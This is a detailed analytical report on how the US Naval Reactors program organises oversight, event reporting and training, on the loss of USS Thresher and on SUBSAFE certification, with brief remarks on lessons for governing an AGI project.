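| Level | Who receives the reviewer's findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manager of the work | The lead laboratory's own project managers |
| 1 | Senior managers in the same chain of command | Managers at the laboratory that isn't leading the design |
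| 2 | The top of the program, from outside that chain | NR's reactor safety head and the laboratories' safety committees |
| 3 | An authority above the program | NAVSEA's SUBSAFE office |
| 4 | Authorities outside the organization | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when it reviews a new naval design |
| 5 | A different organization, which also pays for the review | Congress's auditors |

Most of NR's routine checking falls between levels 0 and 2. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, examines new naval designs but doesn't license them, and Congress's auditors visit only occasionally. NASA's team pointed out that more independent reviewers often know less about a program's current details. The second laboratory ranks only at level 1, but its engineers may find an error that a more independent reviewer would miss.

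They may also share the first laboratory's mistaken assumptions. Both laboratories work for the same customer, follow the same technical requirements and specialize in the same type of reactor. They also no longer have separate operators, as they did in 2003, when Bechtel ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls. Bechtel later held both contracts, and in July 2018 Naval Reactors (2018) announced that Fluor Marine Propulsion would take over the combined Naval Nuclear Laboratory. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* put the value at about $30 billion over ten years.

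When Bettis finds fault with a Knolls design, it is now criticizing another part of the same company. Fluor's fixed fee limits what it could gain by hiding the problem, but wanting its contract renewed could still give it a reason to hide it. Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* reports that the current contract runs through 2028.

### The case against one powerful director

Unresolved disputes at NR all go to the director, who can also hold any letter and who personally authorizes the first chain reaction in each new ship's reactor. NASA compared how technical disputes move upward in several programs and found that those at NR ended with the director, while a dispute over the non-nuclear parts of a new submarine could go as high as an Assistant Secretary of the Navy.

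Rickover defended this concentration by arguing that when something goes wrong, it must be possible to identify the one person responsible. In the article that Yang reprints, he also insisted that an independent source check his work. But anyone who can choose and overrule the checkers may not get an honest check, and Rickover's career gives reason for concern on this point.

The submarine officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's history calls Rickover "a law unto himself" and the "czar" of naval nuclear power. He says that Rickover accepted only one ultimate authority, and that naval officers and industry executives who were slow to see this were likely to lose their jobs. He adds that Rickover got rid of each potential successor and ignored his own failing powers as he aged. This is one man's judgment, but he also describes himself as a devotee of the nuclear submarine from the beginning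 and gives Rickover's harsh methods much of the credit for the program's success.

Rickover's stated views on dissent were different. NASA quotes him as saying that a manager must encourage disagreement and teach staff to argue forcefully for views they oppose. Perhaps he welcomed technical arguments but not challenges to his own position. That would fit both accounts, but it would mean that the rules for dissent were weakest when the director himself was the problem.

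Rickover's choice of a single reactor type, the pressurized-water reactor, is a less clear-cut example. Seawolf's leaks had given him a good reason to abandon sodium cooling. Staying with one type also let NR apply each lesson to later ships, and by 2003 it had developed 27 different plant designs. But a weakness common to pressurized-water reactors could affect the whole nuclear fleet, and no other office in the Navy could continue work on an alternative in case he was wrong. Even if he chose well, his judgment also affected reactors outside the Navy, because he directed the construction of the Shippingport power station, which used pressurized water too.

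The clearest failure of accountability came to light after Rickover retired. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him for accepting more than $67,000 worth of gifts, including jewelry, over 16 years from General Dynamics, which built many of the submarines. Rickover said the gifts had never influenced his decisions, and Lehman was not a neutral judge, since he had pushed Rickover into retirement. There is no evidence that the gifts affected reactor safety. But Rickover had held his own staff to a much stricter standard, and NR's internal checks did not stop him from breaking it. Yang quotes him telling a representative at a contractor's site not to dine with the company's people or even let their dogs make friends.

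Defenders of NR can reply that the dissent rules make a director's errors easier to catch. A director who overrules the radiological controls engineer knows the objection and leaves a record that could be damaging if the valve later fails. This restrains a director who cares about safety or reputation. It would do less to restrain one who was confident of being right, because the dissenter has no formal way to appeal the decision.

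The orderly successions since 1982 are better evidence that NR can work without its founder. Houston, the current director, is the eighth since 1948, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Houston takes over top post at Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. His predecessor, Frank Caldwell, served from August 2015 to January 2024. The Australian Naval Institute's *New US naval reactors director* reports more than 800 reactor-years of safe operation in that time. NR has added about 2,200 reactor-years since NASA's study, all long after Rickover left. These reactor-years are too few to prove much on their own, but nothing in the public record suggests that the program collapsed without him.

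But his successors have all been naval officers who rose through the program. The U.S. Navy's *Secretary Del Toro Presides Over Naval Reactors Change of Command* (2024) quotes a speaker who called the directors a "small, storied club." A new director can reverse a predecessor's mistake, but is less likely to question an assumption that the whole program shares.

The eight-year term prevents another 33-year tenure, but it also protects a poor director. Eight years is short compared with the life of a naval reactor, so a successor usually has time to correct a bad decision. A monopoly AGI project might make its most important decisions within a single director's term, and the next director would then arrive too late to correct them.

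## How Naval Reactors trains people and reports problems

Most people who run naval reactors have never worked at NR's headquarters, and they are often at sea, where headquarters staff can't watch them. NR therefore chooses and trains them carefully and expects them to report whenever something goes wrong.

### Selection, training and examination

At least two senior NR engineers interview every officer who applies to operate reactors in the fleet. As NASA found in 2003, the director then interviews each applicant and makes the final decision. Engineers who want to work at headquarters interview with three senior people and then with the director. Those who get in commit to five years and spend six months at a reactor engineering school run by the Bettis laboratory.

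The interviews make the director accountable for the quality of every officer, but they also let directors choose the people who may later criticize them. NASA's report has no evidence on how well the interviews predict performance.

Operators train for more than a year before they qualify. GAO (1991), a review of NR's land-based sites by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes the course that Navy officers and the training reactors' civilian supervisors both took. They spent six months in a classroom studying subjects such as reactor dynamics, then six months at a working reactor, with written and oral exams. The supervisors then spent about four more years qualifying to run a shift. The NRC required a shift supervisor at a commercial plant to have a high school diploma and four years of experience and training.

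NR ran seven land-based training reactors in 1991. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, list only one today, plus two converted submarines in use at a pier in Charleston, South Carolina. NR has added simulators that look like the inside of a propulsion plant but contain no high voltage or hot, pressurized fluid, so trainees can practice for emergencies without the risk of burns. Every operator still has to qualify on a real reactor before going to sea.

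Training continues on board. On most ships, operators take a written exam at least once a month. Operators must also requalify every two years by passing a written exam and sometimes an oral one. The captain, the second-in-command and the chief engineer are exempt, though they oversee the training and teach much of it.

Once a year, a board of four to seven people from outside the ship examines the crew for two or three days. One or two of them are senior officers who have commanded a ship. The board gives the whole engineering department a written test, questions some of its members, reads its records and watches the crew respond to simulated emergencies.

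This board is independent of the crew but not of NR. It reports to the ship's superiors and to NR at the same time, and it applies standards that NR's director sets. It is well placed to notice when a crew falls short of those standards, but not when the standards themselves are wrong. Exams also measure competence only if people take them honestly, and sailors have sometimes cheated on them or falsified logs.

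### Studying the Challenger disaster

NR reports no reactor accident of its own, so it teaches from other organizations' accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It also runs a three-hour seminar on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had advised against launching, but their managers reversed that advice after NASA officials objected.

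The seminar starts with the O-ring failure and the timeline of decisions, then moves to an open discussion. The main lesson for managers is that they have to seek out minority opinions, because an engineer who thinks everyone else has agreed may keep quiet even where the rules allow dissent.

By May 2003 the Knolls laboratory had given the seminar 143 times to more than 5,000 people, or about 35 per session, few enough for most to speak. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session, three months after the loss of Columbia. NASA knew the Challenger story well and still lost a second shuttle, so teaching the story can't be enough. Teaching it probably helps more at NR, where the concurrence rules let a dissenting engineer hold up a decision.

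### From a wrong fuse to a report

NR requires its ships and sites to report departures from normal operation, including any unexpected performance by equipment or people. Even a problem with paperwork or training can lead to an event report.

In one event GAO describes, a student at a training reactor was supposed to clean and inspect some fuses but removed the wrong ones. The plant briefly lost power and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. The mistake did not endanger anyone. GAO mentions only that more training followed, but NR's 2003 procedures and a few invented details can fill in the rest.

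As soon as the plant is stable, a supervisor gathers the student, the instructor and anyone else involved for a meeting that NR calls a critique. They meet to establish what happened and how while people still remember it clearly, and nobody is supposed to assign blame. Suppose the group learns that two fuse panels look almost identical, and that the instructor was helping another student at the time. As a short-term fix, they agree to stop all fuse work by students until someone has labeled the panels.

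The site also has to decide how serious the event was. NR pictures its problems as a triangle with three levels:

- *Incidents* are at the top. The ship's captain or the head of the site must write a report on each one, which goes directly to NR's director.
- *Near misses* are in the middle. Local managers usually hold a formal review, and headquarters gets involved in some of them.
- *Deficiencies* are at the bottom and are the most common. The missing label would have been one if somebody had noticed it before the student made the mistake.

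The wrong fuses shut down a reactor, so the site had to send a formal report. If the instructor had stopped the student in time, a local critique might have been enough. Local critiques still matter to headquarters because the examining board and NR's auditors later read them to judge how well the site finds its own faults.

The report sorts causes into procedures, material, personnel and design, and an event can have several. Here the student's error is a personnel cause and the look-alike panels are a design cause. For the most significant events, senior managers hold a second meeting to find the root causes and choose long-term remedies. They might decide to give the two panels differently shaped covers.

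Engineers at headquarters then assess whether the remedy would prevent a repeat. The report stays open until the site has finished the work, and somebody must later check that the remedy was effective, perhaps by watching the next class of students do the same job. The director gets a copy of the report, and NR also sends it to other parts of the program so that another site with the same panels can change them before anyone there pulls the wrong fuse.

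Three of the four typical events in GAO's account ended with more training for the person who had made the mistake, which is natural at a school. But retraining is also the easiest fix to order, and in this example it would leave the confusing panels in place for the next student.

NR's nine training reactors had produced more than 12,000 reports in 247 reactor-years by July 1990, or almost one a week for each reactor. If all 97 of NR's present reactors produced reports at the same rate, the director would receive about 13 a day. The real number is probably lower, since ships carry fewer beginners, but a director could still personally investigate only a small share. The system depends on engineers at headquarters who can recognize the important reports.

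### Whether small faults lead to large ones

NR collects so many trivial reports because it believes that controlling small problems prevents big ones. Officers about to take command of a ship hear one instructor talk about megacuries of radioactivity and then another about picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. They learn that a captain who worries about picocuries should never have to deal with megacuries. NR therefore treats any radioactive contamination of a person's skin as a significant event.

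Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, made an earlier version of this triangle famous in the 1930s. He estimated that for each major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Critics of such triangles doubt that small and large accidents have the same causes. A factory could, for example, prevent nearly every cut and sprain while one of its pressure vessels slowly corroded.

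The reports from the training reactors don't settle this, because they fit two explanations equally well. At Heinrich's ratio, 12,000 minor events would have come with about 36 serious ones, and there were none. NR could answer that fixing the small faults prevented the serious ones, while a critic could answer that a blown fuse or a loose wire was never likely to damage a reactor.

NR's workplace safety figures are a better test, because NR counts dangerous events separately from injuries. Since 2007 it has counted serious near misses, in which nobody needed more than first aid but somebody could have, such as a fall of more than six feet or work at a height without the required protection. Mueller and colleagues report between 36 and 39 near misses a year from 2021 to 2024, then 51 in 2025. Yet the injury rate hardly changed in 2025, rising from 0.70 to 0.73 per 200,000 hours worked, which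 is about what 100 people work in a year.

The injuries and the near misses also happened to different people. Most near misses involving falls were among subcontractors on construction and renovation projects, but the injury rate in construction went down. A major reason for the small overall rise in injuries was that security guards were hurting themselves in fitness training and tests, so NR brought in sports physiologists to improve their warm-ups. A manager who looked only at injuries would also have helped the guards, but could have missed the danger on the building sites.

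So the critics are right that a count of minor harm can be a poor measure of serious danger. But the figures support a narrower version of NR's theory. Only two people have died from their work at these sites since 1970, and both were subcontractors who fell. NR selects near misses by what could have happened, and they resemble those deaths much more closely than the injuries do. Two deaths and five years of figures are weak evidence, though, and more diligent reporting might explain part of the jump in 2025.

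By this narrower standard, the wrong fuses deserved a report because they shut down a reactor, and a reactor shutdown is apparently how Thresher lost propulsion. GAO also describes a worker who entered a reactor compartment without a pocket radiation meter, though he was wearing his main one. That mistake seems unlikely to lead to a damaged core.

NR might still want to know about the missing meter as a sign of careless habits. But one episode in GAO's report is evidence against relying on habits. In 1986 Navy personnel directed by the Knolls laboratory spent three months removing asbestos at the Kesselring site in New York, and airborne asbestos exceeded federal limits. NR's investigators found fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned, performed and controlled the work. GAO judged the laboratories' radiation controls sound, so strict habits with one hazard had apparently not spread to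 another. Knolls solved the problem by writing asbestos procedures and training that matched its existing ones for radiation as closely as possible.

An AGI project would have more trouble than Naval Reactors in deciding which small events to collect. Engineers understand how a reactor core melts, so they can work out whether a given fault is a step toward a meltdown. Nobody has seen the catastrophe an AGI project would most want to prevent, so its staff would partly be guessing which minor failures lead to it.

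### Alarms, letters and inspectors

A reporting system is only useful if people notice the fault. Before the Three Mile Island accident began, more than 50 of the control room's roughly 800 alarms were active. About 100 more went off at the start, and the operators had to work out which mattered. NR limits its alarms to those that require an operator to act. The crew must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm they can't clear, and naval plants do not routinely run with uncorrected alarms.

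This rule works because it covers both designers and crews. Crews would have to ignore some alarms to get any work done if designers added them freely, and even a short list of alarms would soon become meaningless if crews could leave them uncorrected.

The director also learns about problems that never set off an alarm through regular letters. The heads of the field offices, their technical assistants and the laboratories' general managers write to the director every two weeks, and many of the managers one level below the general managers write every four weeks. A ship's captain writes every three months, or monthly while the ship is in maintenance, and covers the crew's training in detail. Anyone who writes a letter must also discuss its subject with the responsible engineers at headquarters. The engineers can then start on the problem before the director asks about it, and correct any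 mistakes in the letter.

The field offices do most of NR's daily inspection. In 2003, each laboratory's office had about 70 people and each shipyard's had between 6 and 20. At shipyards and training reactors, inspectors usually arrive unannounced and may come on any of the three daily shifts. When they find a fault, the manager responsible has a week to reply with a plan to correct it. At Knolls, around 1990, inspectors also watched the training reactors for 36 hours straight once a quarter.

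An inspector who sees an unsafe operation can stop it on the spot. NR officials said in 2003 that this rarely happened, because sites preferred to stop the work themselves first. If an inspector did have a training reactor shut down, it could not restart without the director's agreement. A site manager with a schedule to keep therefore could not get it restarted by pressuring the inspector or appealing to a more sympathetic local superior.

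NR also gives sites a reason to look for their own faults. Before a major evaluation, the site has to write an honest account of its weaknesses. The field office writes a separate assessment of the site, and a team from headquarters compares both with what it finds. NR criticizes a site for missing a problem as well as for having one, so a manager who hides a fault risks being criticized twice.

The heads of field offices come from headquarters and often return there to fill the top jobs. This protects them from pressure by the shipyard or laboratory they inspect, but not by NR itself. They would need unusual courage to report that the director's own policy was unsafe. They also stay ashore, so at sea NR has to rely on the captain's reports and the yearly examination.

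### Who checks the owner

GAO carried out the fullest outside check on this system. The chairman of a House subcommittee asked for it in 1989 after allegations that NR's sites had overexposed workers to radiation, used unsafe reactor designs and mishandled asbestos and waste. The auditors worked from January 1990 to February 1991 and had full access to NR's information. They wrote to more than 4,000 people who worked at Knolls, inviting anyone with concerns to contact them in Albany in the evening or at weekends.

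The auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports: all those since the start of 1988, all those about certain safety systems or possible risks to the environment, and all those since 1983 that NR had rated slightly more significant than the rest. The events were typically insignificant, and none had damaged reactor fuel. The auditors also counted 919 formal audits by the field offices in three years and found that nearly all the faults uncovered were minor. According to NASA, the auditors told a House panel that they had found "no significant deficiencies" in environmental, health and safety practices. Their final report made no recommendations, but it called the asbestos episode of 1986 serious.

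The auditors focused on the reports most likely to matter, so they probably did not miss a serious event that a site had reported honestly. They were much less likely to find one that nobody had reported, although the letter to employees helped. Their review covered only laboratories and training reactors on land, not ships, where most of NR's reactors are.

Secrecy makes this kind of check hard to repeat. The auditors questioned the classification of 11 documents, and NR agreed that six of them should not have been classified at all. One classified report described an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. GAO concluded that NR was overcautious about foreign spies rather than hiding its mistakes, but that the secrecy had fed public suspicion.

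The NRC has the necessary access and expertise, and NR has often asked it to review designs. The NRC objected that one training reactor could release too much radioactivity in an accident, and NR modified the plant. At a reactor in Idaho, a hypothetical severe accident would have exposed people at the site boundary to more radiation than civilian siting rules allow. The NRC accepted the reactor because hardly anyone lived nearby and the emergency plans were good. NR evidently takes the NRC's advice seriously, but it seeks that advice voluntarily, and the NRC does not inspect NR's daily operations.

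The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, oversees safety at the Department of Energy's other defense nuclear sites, but GAO noted that NR is exempt from review by both the board and the NRC. Outside regulators have legal power over NR's pollution, but not over how it runs its reactors. New York's environmental inspectors visited Knolls and Kesselring 24 times in two and a half years and found nothing reportable. Pennsylvania cited Bettis in 1990 for polluting groundwater through its past waste disposal.

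In August 2015 the Department of Energy's inspector general received a complaint that NR lacked adequate safety analyses for some of its nuclear facilities, had not updated others, and had broken department rules when modifying facilities. The inspector general's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) found no sign that NR's safety policies were inadequate. It partly substantiated the allegation about updates but not the other two.

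In 2011, NR compared its own practices with the department's nuclear safety rule. It concluded that its practices were at least as safe overall, but it identified several major differences that deserved more study. By 2016 it had dealt with two of these but had not fully considered three others, which mostly involved bringing together scattered safety documents and procedures. An employee raised similar concerns inside NR in May 2015, and NR wrote a plan to address them. The employee resigned in July and complained to the inspector general in August. NR then put the plan off until 2017 because it had higher priorities.

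These gaps were modest, and NR may have been right that they could wait. But the Department of Energy's rule exempts NR, so the department's Office of Inspector General could only suggest that NR finish the work, and no regulator could set a deadline.

The inspector general would probably not have looked at the matter without the complaint. GAO's 14-month review also began with allegations, as did an earlier inquiry in which GAO (1980) examined 17 claims of safety violations made by two former instructors who had worked at NR's training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut. No outside regulator routinely inspects NR's reactors, so much of the closest scrutiny NR has received happened only because somebody was willing to complain.

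## How Thresher was lost and how SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

Nobody knows for certain why Thresher sank. The Navy's explanation starts with a burst pipe joint, and the shipyard and the Bureau of Ships, NAVSEA's predecessor, were responsible for such joints. A group of researchers who have studied the case since 2017 think the reactor shut down first, while the crew was following procedures that NR had approved. The accident led to SUBSAFE, but NR's own decisions may have contributed to it.

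### The last nine minutes

Thresher was the first of a class built to hunt Soviet submarines at greater depths than earlier boats could reach. The U.S. Naval Institute (2023) puts its test depth, the deepest it was supposed to go, at 1,300 feet, compared with 700 for other postwar submarines. In November 1962 its captain wrote that the boat's most dangerous weakness was the risk of flooding near test depth. He left in January 1963, and a new captain took the boat to sea on April 9, after almost nine months of repairs and changes at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. The boat carried 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians.

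The next morning Thresher began a deep dive about 200 miles off the New England coast. A rescue ship, USS Skylark, waited above and kept in touch by underwater telephone. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) combines what Skylark's crew heard with underwater sound data from another Navy command.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:47 | Thresher reports that it is starting the dive |
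| 9:09 | The boat is at test depth |
| 9:10 | It reports a change of course and mentions no trouble |
| 9:10 to 9:11 | Noise that could be air blowing into the ballast tanks |
| 9:11 | The reactor's coolant pumps stop running at fast speed |
| 9:13 | "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Am attempting to blow." |
| 9:13 to 9:14 | A second, shorter noise like a ballast blow |
| 9:16 to 9:17 | Two garbled messages, one including the words "test depth" |
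| 9:18 | A powerful low-frequency noise, probably the hull collapsing |

A court of inquiry made up of five officers sat for eight weeks and concluded that the loss "in all probability" began with water entering the engine room through a hole between two and five inches across. Even a two-inch hole is dangerous at depth. By the court's figures, it lets in 7.9 tons of water a minute at 700 feet. Thresher's drain pump could remove 1.1 tons a minute at that depth, and blowing the ballast tanks could offset another 12.4. The flow increases with the square root of depth, so at 1,300 feet the same hole would admit nearly 11 tons a minute, while the pump and the air system would be weaker. A four-inch hole would admit four times as much.

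In the Navy's account, which Sullivan gave to Congress, the crew couldn't reach the equipment they needed to stop the leak, and spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. Without propulsion, the crew had to rely on blowing the ballast tanks, but moisture in the compressed air froze and blocked the pipes. When the court had the shipyard try a long blow on a sister ship, USS Tinosa, ice blocked the strainers in the air line and broke them in about 30 seconds. A loss of electrical power also automatically shut off three of Thresher's four banks of air, and the crew then had to wait 10 to 50 seconds before they could blow at all.

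On April 10 the crew had about eight minutes to work around these problems, from the first possible sign of trouble to the collapse of the hull. In a dockside drill about ten days earlier, they had needed 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak in the engine room, partly because the shipyard had changed the piping.

### Four hundred suspect joints

The case that a pipe joint burst depends largely on an inspection that the shipyard never finished. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. In silver brazing, workers melt a silver alloy into the gap between two pipes. This is cheaper and easier than welding, but a joint can pass a pressure test even if the alloy has bonded to only a small part of the surface. By 1962 shipyards had an ultrasonic test that could measure the bond. That August the Bureau of Ships told Portsmouth to keep at least one test team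 working throughout Thresher's stay and to examine as many joints as possible.

The team had tested 145 of the old joints by November 29, and 20 of them (13.8%) fell below the Bureau's standard. Applying that rate to all 3,000 joints gives about 414 substandard ones, the source of the Navy's figure of "more than 400". If the 145 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 9% to 20%, or 270 to 610 joints.

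The tested joints weren't a random sample. The team tested only those it could reach without removing insulation, and these may also have been easier to braze well. Results from other submarines suggest that the true figure was higher. About 22% of the joints tested on USS Sculpin and USS Skipjack in 1962 failed, and the same rate on Thresher would mean around 670 bad joints. But some of Skipjack's joints went to the ultrasonic team because they already looked bad. A shipyard officer testified that of 109 others chosen "on a random basis," 18 failed, or 17%.

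The standard required the alloy to bond over at least 40% of the joint's surface, but a joint that fell short could still hold. In the spring of 1962 the Bureau knowingly left six joints that did not fully meet the standard in Thresher's hydraulic system, and all six survived tests in which the Navy set off 10,000-pound explosive charges near the boat. Many senior officers argued that any joint that had survived those explosions, a pressure test and about 40 dives to test depth must be sound.

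Forty safe dives are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because they are consistent with a risk of about 7% on each dive. The same arithmetic limits what NR's accident-free years can prove. Nearly all of the dives also came before the explosions. The officers had a recent warning, too. In November 1960, a five-inch brazed joint on USS Barbel gave way at about 650 feet, and investigators blamed poor quality control at Portsmouth.

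On November 29 the yard's quality assurance division reported the 13.8% figure and asked whether to strip the insulation from more pipes. On December 4 managers decided not to. The yard's commander and Thresher's captain knew, but nobody told the Bureau of Ships or the captain's superiors. The yard had agreed from the start to test the old joints only if this wouldn't delay the boat, but the boat stayed until April as other work grew from an estimated 35,000 man-days to more than 100,000.

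### The case for a reactor shutdown first

The court's findings stayed largely secret for more than half a century. In Bryant (2020), *Did flawed operational rules doom the Thresher?*, a retired submarine captain describes suing the Navy in July 2019 after it failed to answer his request for the records. A federal judge ordered their release in February 2020. The Navy released the first documents that September and had released more than 4,000 pages by 2023.

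In a 2021 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, James Bryant and his fellow researchers, who don't think a large pipe burst, begin their explanation with the pumps that pushed cooling water through the reactor. Thresher was running the pumps at fast speed, which took so much electricity that only the steam-driven generators could supply it. If those generators stopped, the pumps stopped too, and the reactor automatically shut down. At slow speed, the pumps could have kept running on the battery, and the reactor could have kept the boat moving.

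On this account, an electrical failure stopped the pumps at 9:11. The boat was already a little too heavy, perhaps from small leaks, and without propulsion it began to sink. The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air. This sequence does not require major flooding in the engine room.

The main evidence is that nobody reported the sound of major flooding. Bruce Rule, who analyzed the acoustic data for the court and worked for the Office of Naval Intelligence for 42 years, has said that his chart of Thresher's last 20 minutes lacked the strong, resonant noise that such flooding makes. Skylark's crew heard air blowing and the hull collapsing, but no flooding. The captain's phrase "minor difficulties" also seems an odd way to describe a jet of seawater at that pressure. The court had such a jet aimed at electronic equipment in a dry dock, and the jet produced tremendous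 force, fog and noise.

Rule's chart is missing. The Navy released a chart, but Rule said it was not the one he had used, so this part of the argument depends on his memory. Memories of the accident are not always reliable. In *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, a 50th-anniversary collection of recollections, one officer remembers listening to a tape on which Thresher's captain reported "flooding in the engine room." But according to *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (Callaghan, 1987), the court had to piece the messages together from an incomplete log and the escort crew's recollections. The Navy began requiring escorts to record these conversations only after the accident.

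The court did consider a shutdown at 9:11. The sound data showed that the pumps had stopped running fast, but not whether they had stopped altogether or the crew had switched them to slow. The court compared three computer simulations and thought the one with an immediate shutdown unlikely, because the boat would have climbed only about 100 feet before the captain described his difficulties as minor. In the simulation it preferred, a hole of just over four inches opened first, the crew slowed the pumps on purpose, and the boat climbed to about 750 feet before it lost power.

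That version also has a problem, because it puts the start of the flooding at about 9:09, a minute before Thresher calmly reported a change of course. The times are approximate, so this doesn't refute it. But the court was right to warn in its opinions that conjecture about the accident might become accepted as fact.

A small leak could reconcile the two explanations. Bryant's group estimates that Thresher was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it sank past 1,300 feet. A two-inch hole would let in that much water in under a minute, and a half-inch hole would take about 13 minutes. A leak far too small to call major flooding could therefore have made the boat too heavy, and its spray could also have caused the electrical failure. The evidence doesn't show whether flooding or electrical failure came first. It shows more clearly that once Thresher had lost propulsion at that depth, it had no dependable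 way to return to the surface.

### What NR changed afterward

NR contributed to two of the procedures that left Thresher without propulsion. At a meeting hours before the boat's first sea trials in April 1961, Rickover agreed with the decision to use fast pumps for deep dives, so that full speed would be available at once in an emergency. The extra speed turned out to give little advantage, and nobody told submarine crews that slow pumps were more reliable until the court recommended slow pumps in 1963.

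The other procedure required Thresher's crew to cut off the steam after a reactor shutdown. A reactor stays hot when the chain reaction stops, because its metal and water hold heat and the split atoms in the fuel keep decaying. This heat can make steam for a few more minutes. Rickover testified that this was enough to drive a submarine to the surface, and he had already approved using it on USS George Washington, a missile submarine. The records released by 2023 do not explain why Thresher, which dived much deeper, did not have the same permission.

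After the accident, NR allowed every nuclear submarine to use this leftover steam in an emergency. It also shortened the time needed to restart a reactor. Callaghan writes that Rickover had resisted both changes before Thresher sank, and suggests that they may have been the most important results of the disaster.

He also concluded from interviews with a former Navy Secretary and a retired admiral that Rickover had probably persuaded the court to remove its recommendations about reactor operations. The released record doesn't fit this very well, because it includes criticism of the use of fast pumps and a recommendation to use slow ones on deep dives. The Navy has blacked out other passages, though, so Rickover may have had some of the criticism removed.

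Whatever started the accident, these procedures made it harder to survive. NR's engineers were responsible for keeping the reactor safe, and by that standard they succeeded, since searchers found no radioactivity above the normal background. Responsibility for keeping the boat able to climb was shared, and the court found that no organization at any level of the Navy worked solely on submarine safety. Advocates of single ownership can fairly call this a failure of divided ownership, but NR owned the shutdown procedure and still did not see its consequences for a deep-diving boat.

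### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy limited all its submarines to 500 feet while it worked out what to do. It created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the accident, and issued the first certification rules that December. Over the next 11 years it changed them 37 times before collecting them in a manual.

Some early changes were to the boats themselves. Shipyards added valves that could close off openings in the hull even if the main hydraulic system failed, and put spray guards around reactor control panels. They also installed an emergency system that sends air straight into the ballast tanks through large pipes without strainers. USS Flasher was still under construction, and its builders cut it in two and inserted a 13-foot section, partly to hold more air bottles.

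The lasting part of SUBSAFE is its method of certification. NAVSEA starts by listing what the program covers. The *SUBSAFE boundary* includes every structure, system and component that is critical to keeping water out or recovering from a flood. Examples are the hull, the seawater pipes, the high-pressure air system and the controls that steer the boat up and down. Each class of submarine has books of diagrams that show the boundary, so a worker about to loosen a bolt can look up whether SUBSAFE applies to it.

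NAVSEA certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside the boundary. For each, it requires *objective quality evidence*, meaning signed records based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Sullivan told Congress that NAVSEA will not certify even excellent work without these records.

Under SUBSAFE, a joint without a test record is uncertified, and the boat can't get its certificate until somebody tests or replaces the joint. In 1962, managers at the Portsmouth shipyard instead assumed that an untested joint was sound because it hadn't failed yet. The yard's records for Thresher were so poor that the court had trouble establishing which joints had been pressure-tested.

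Good records can't fix a bad design, however. The strainers that iced up on Thresher were there to keep dirt out of the air valves, and the crew had checked before the trials that they were in place. A signed record of that check would have been accurate, but the Navy needed to test whether the system worked at depth, and it had never tried a full blow on Thresher.

SUBSAFE therefore depends on NAVSEA's choice of requirements, which NAVSEA draws mostly from experience. NASA (2002), the first volume of NASA's comparison with the Navy, describes how the specification for each new class builds on the previous one and incorporates lessons from past problems. NASA's team found that the Navy made little use of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely each failure is. SUBSAFE mainly checks whether the boat meets the requirements. That works well when a new boat resembles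 the old ones, but Thresher sank after the Navy had nearly doubled the test depth while keeping many systems designed for shallower boats.

The Virginia class, under construction in 2002, tested this approach because computers would do most of its steering and depth control. A software error could send the boat too deep, but inspectors can't check software by analyzing an alloy or X-raying a weld. NAVSEA wrote ten rules for software that controls critical functions, and the overriding one was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine from the crew. Electric Boat, which designed the class, required suppliers to analyze possible hazards and had its own staff work alongside them, while Navy laboratories separately checked the most critical code. NASA's team thought this approach to software was conservative and thorough but still evolving.

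An AGI project that borrowed SUBSAFE's method would face a problem more like this case than like certifying a pipe joint. It could adopt a similar rule about control, but it would still need a test to show whether a system obeyed it.

### One valve from purchase to certification

An invented example shows how the rules worked together in 2002 and 2003. Suppose a submarine is at Portsmouth for a year-long overhaul, and an inspection finds that a valve in its seawater cooling system no longer closes tightly. The inspection is one of a series that SUBSAFE requires at fixed intervals, because seawater and age can weaken parts that were sound when the boat was new. If an inspection is missed, the Navy can forbid the boat to submerge until it is done or NAVSEA grants a waiver.

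The boundary book shows that the valve is inside the SUBSAFE boundary, so the yard needs to buy a replacement under a contract that includes SUBSAFE's requirements. The buyer can look up the supplier's record in a Navy system that rates each company red, yellow or green for quality and late deliveries. When the valve arrives, inspectors check its papers and test the metal, because two alloys can look alike and perform very differently in seawater. They mark the valve once it passes, and the yard checks the marking against a Navy database before anyone installs it.

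Next, the yard opens the boundary under a procedure called *re-entry control*. Planners write instructions that specify what the mechanics will remove, how they will install the new valve and which tests must follow. Everyone who authorizes, does or tests the work must sign for their part. If a welder joins the valve to the pipe, the weld record and inspection results go into the same file.

Suppose a measurement shows the valve's wall is slightly thinner than the specification allows. Neither the mechanic nor the program manager can accept the valve, even if the mechanic thinks it is close enough and the manager is anxious to free the dry dock. They have to ask the expert who holds technical authority for that kind of equipment. NAVSEA lets some shipyard engineers approve small departures within written limits, and anything larger goes to headquarters. The expert might calculate that the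 wall is still strong enough and grant a waiver, or tell the yard to order another valve. Either way, the file shows who decided and why.

After the valve passes a pressure test, someone who didn't do the work reviews the file for gaps. The yard's quality assurance office then signs to close the re-entry.

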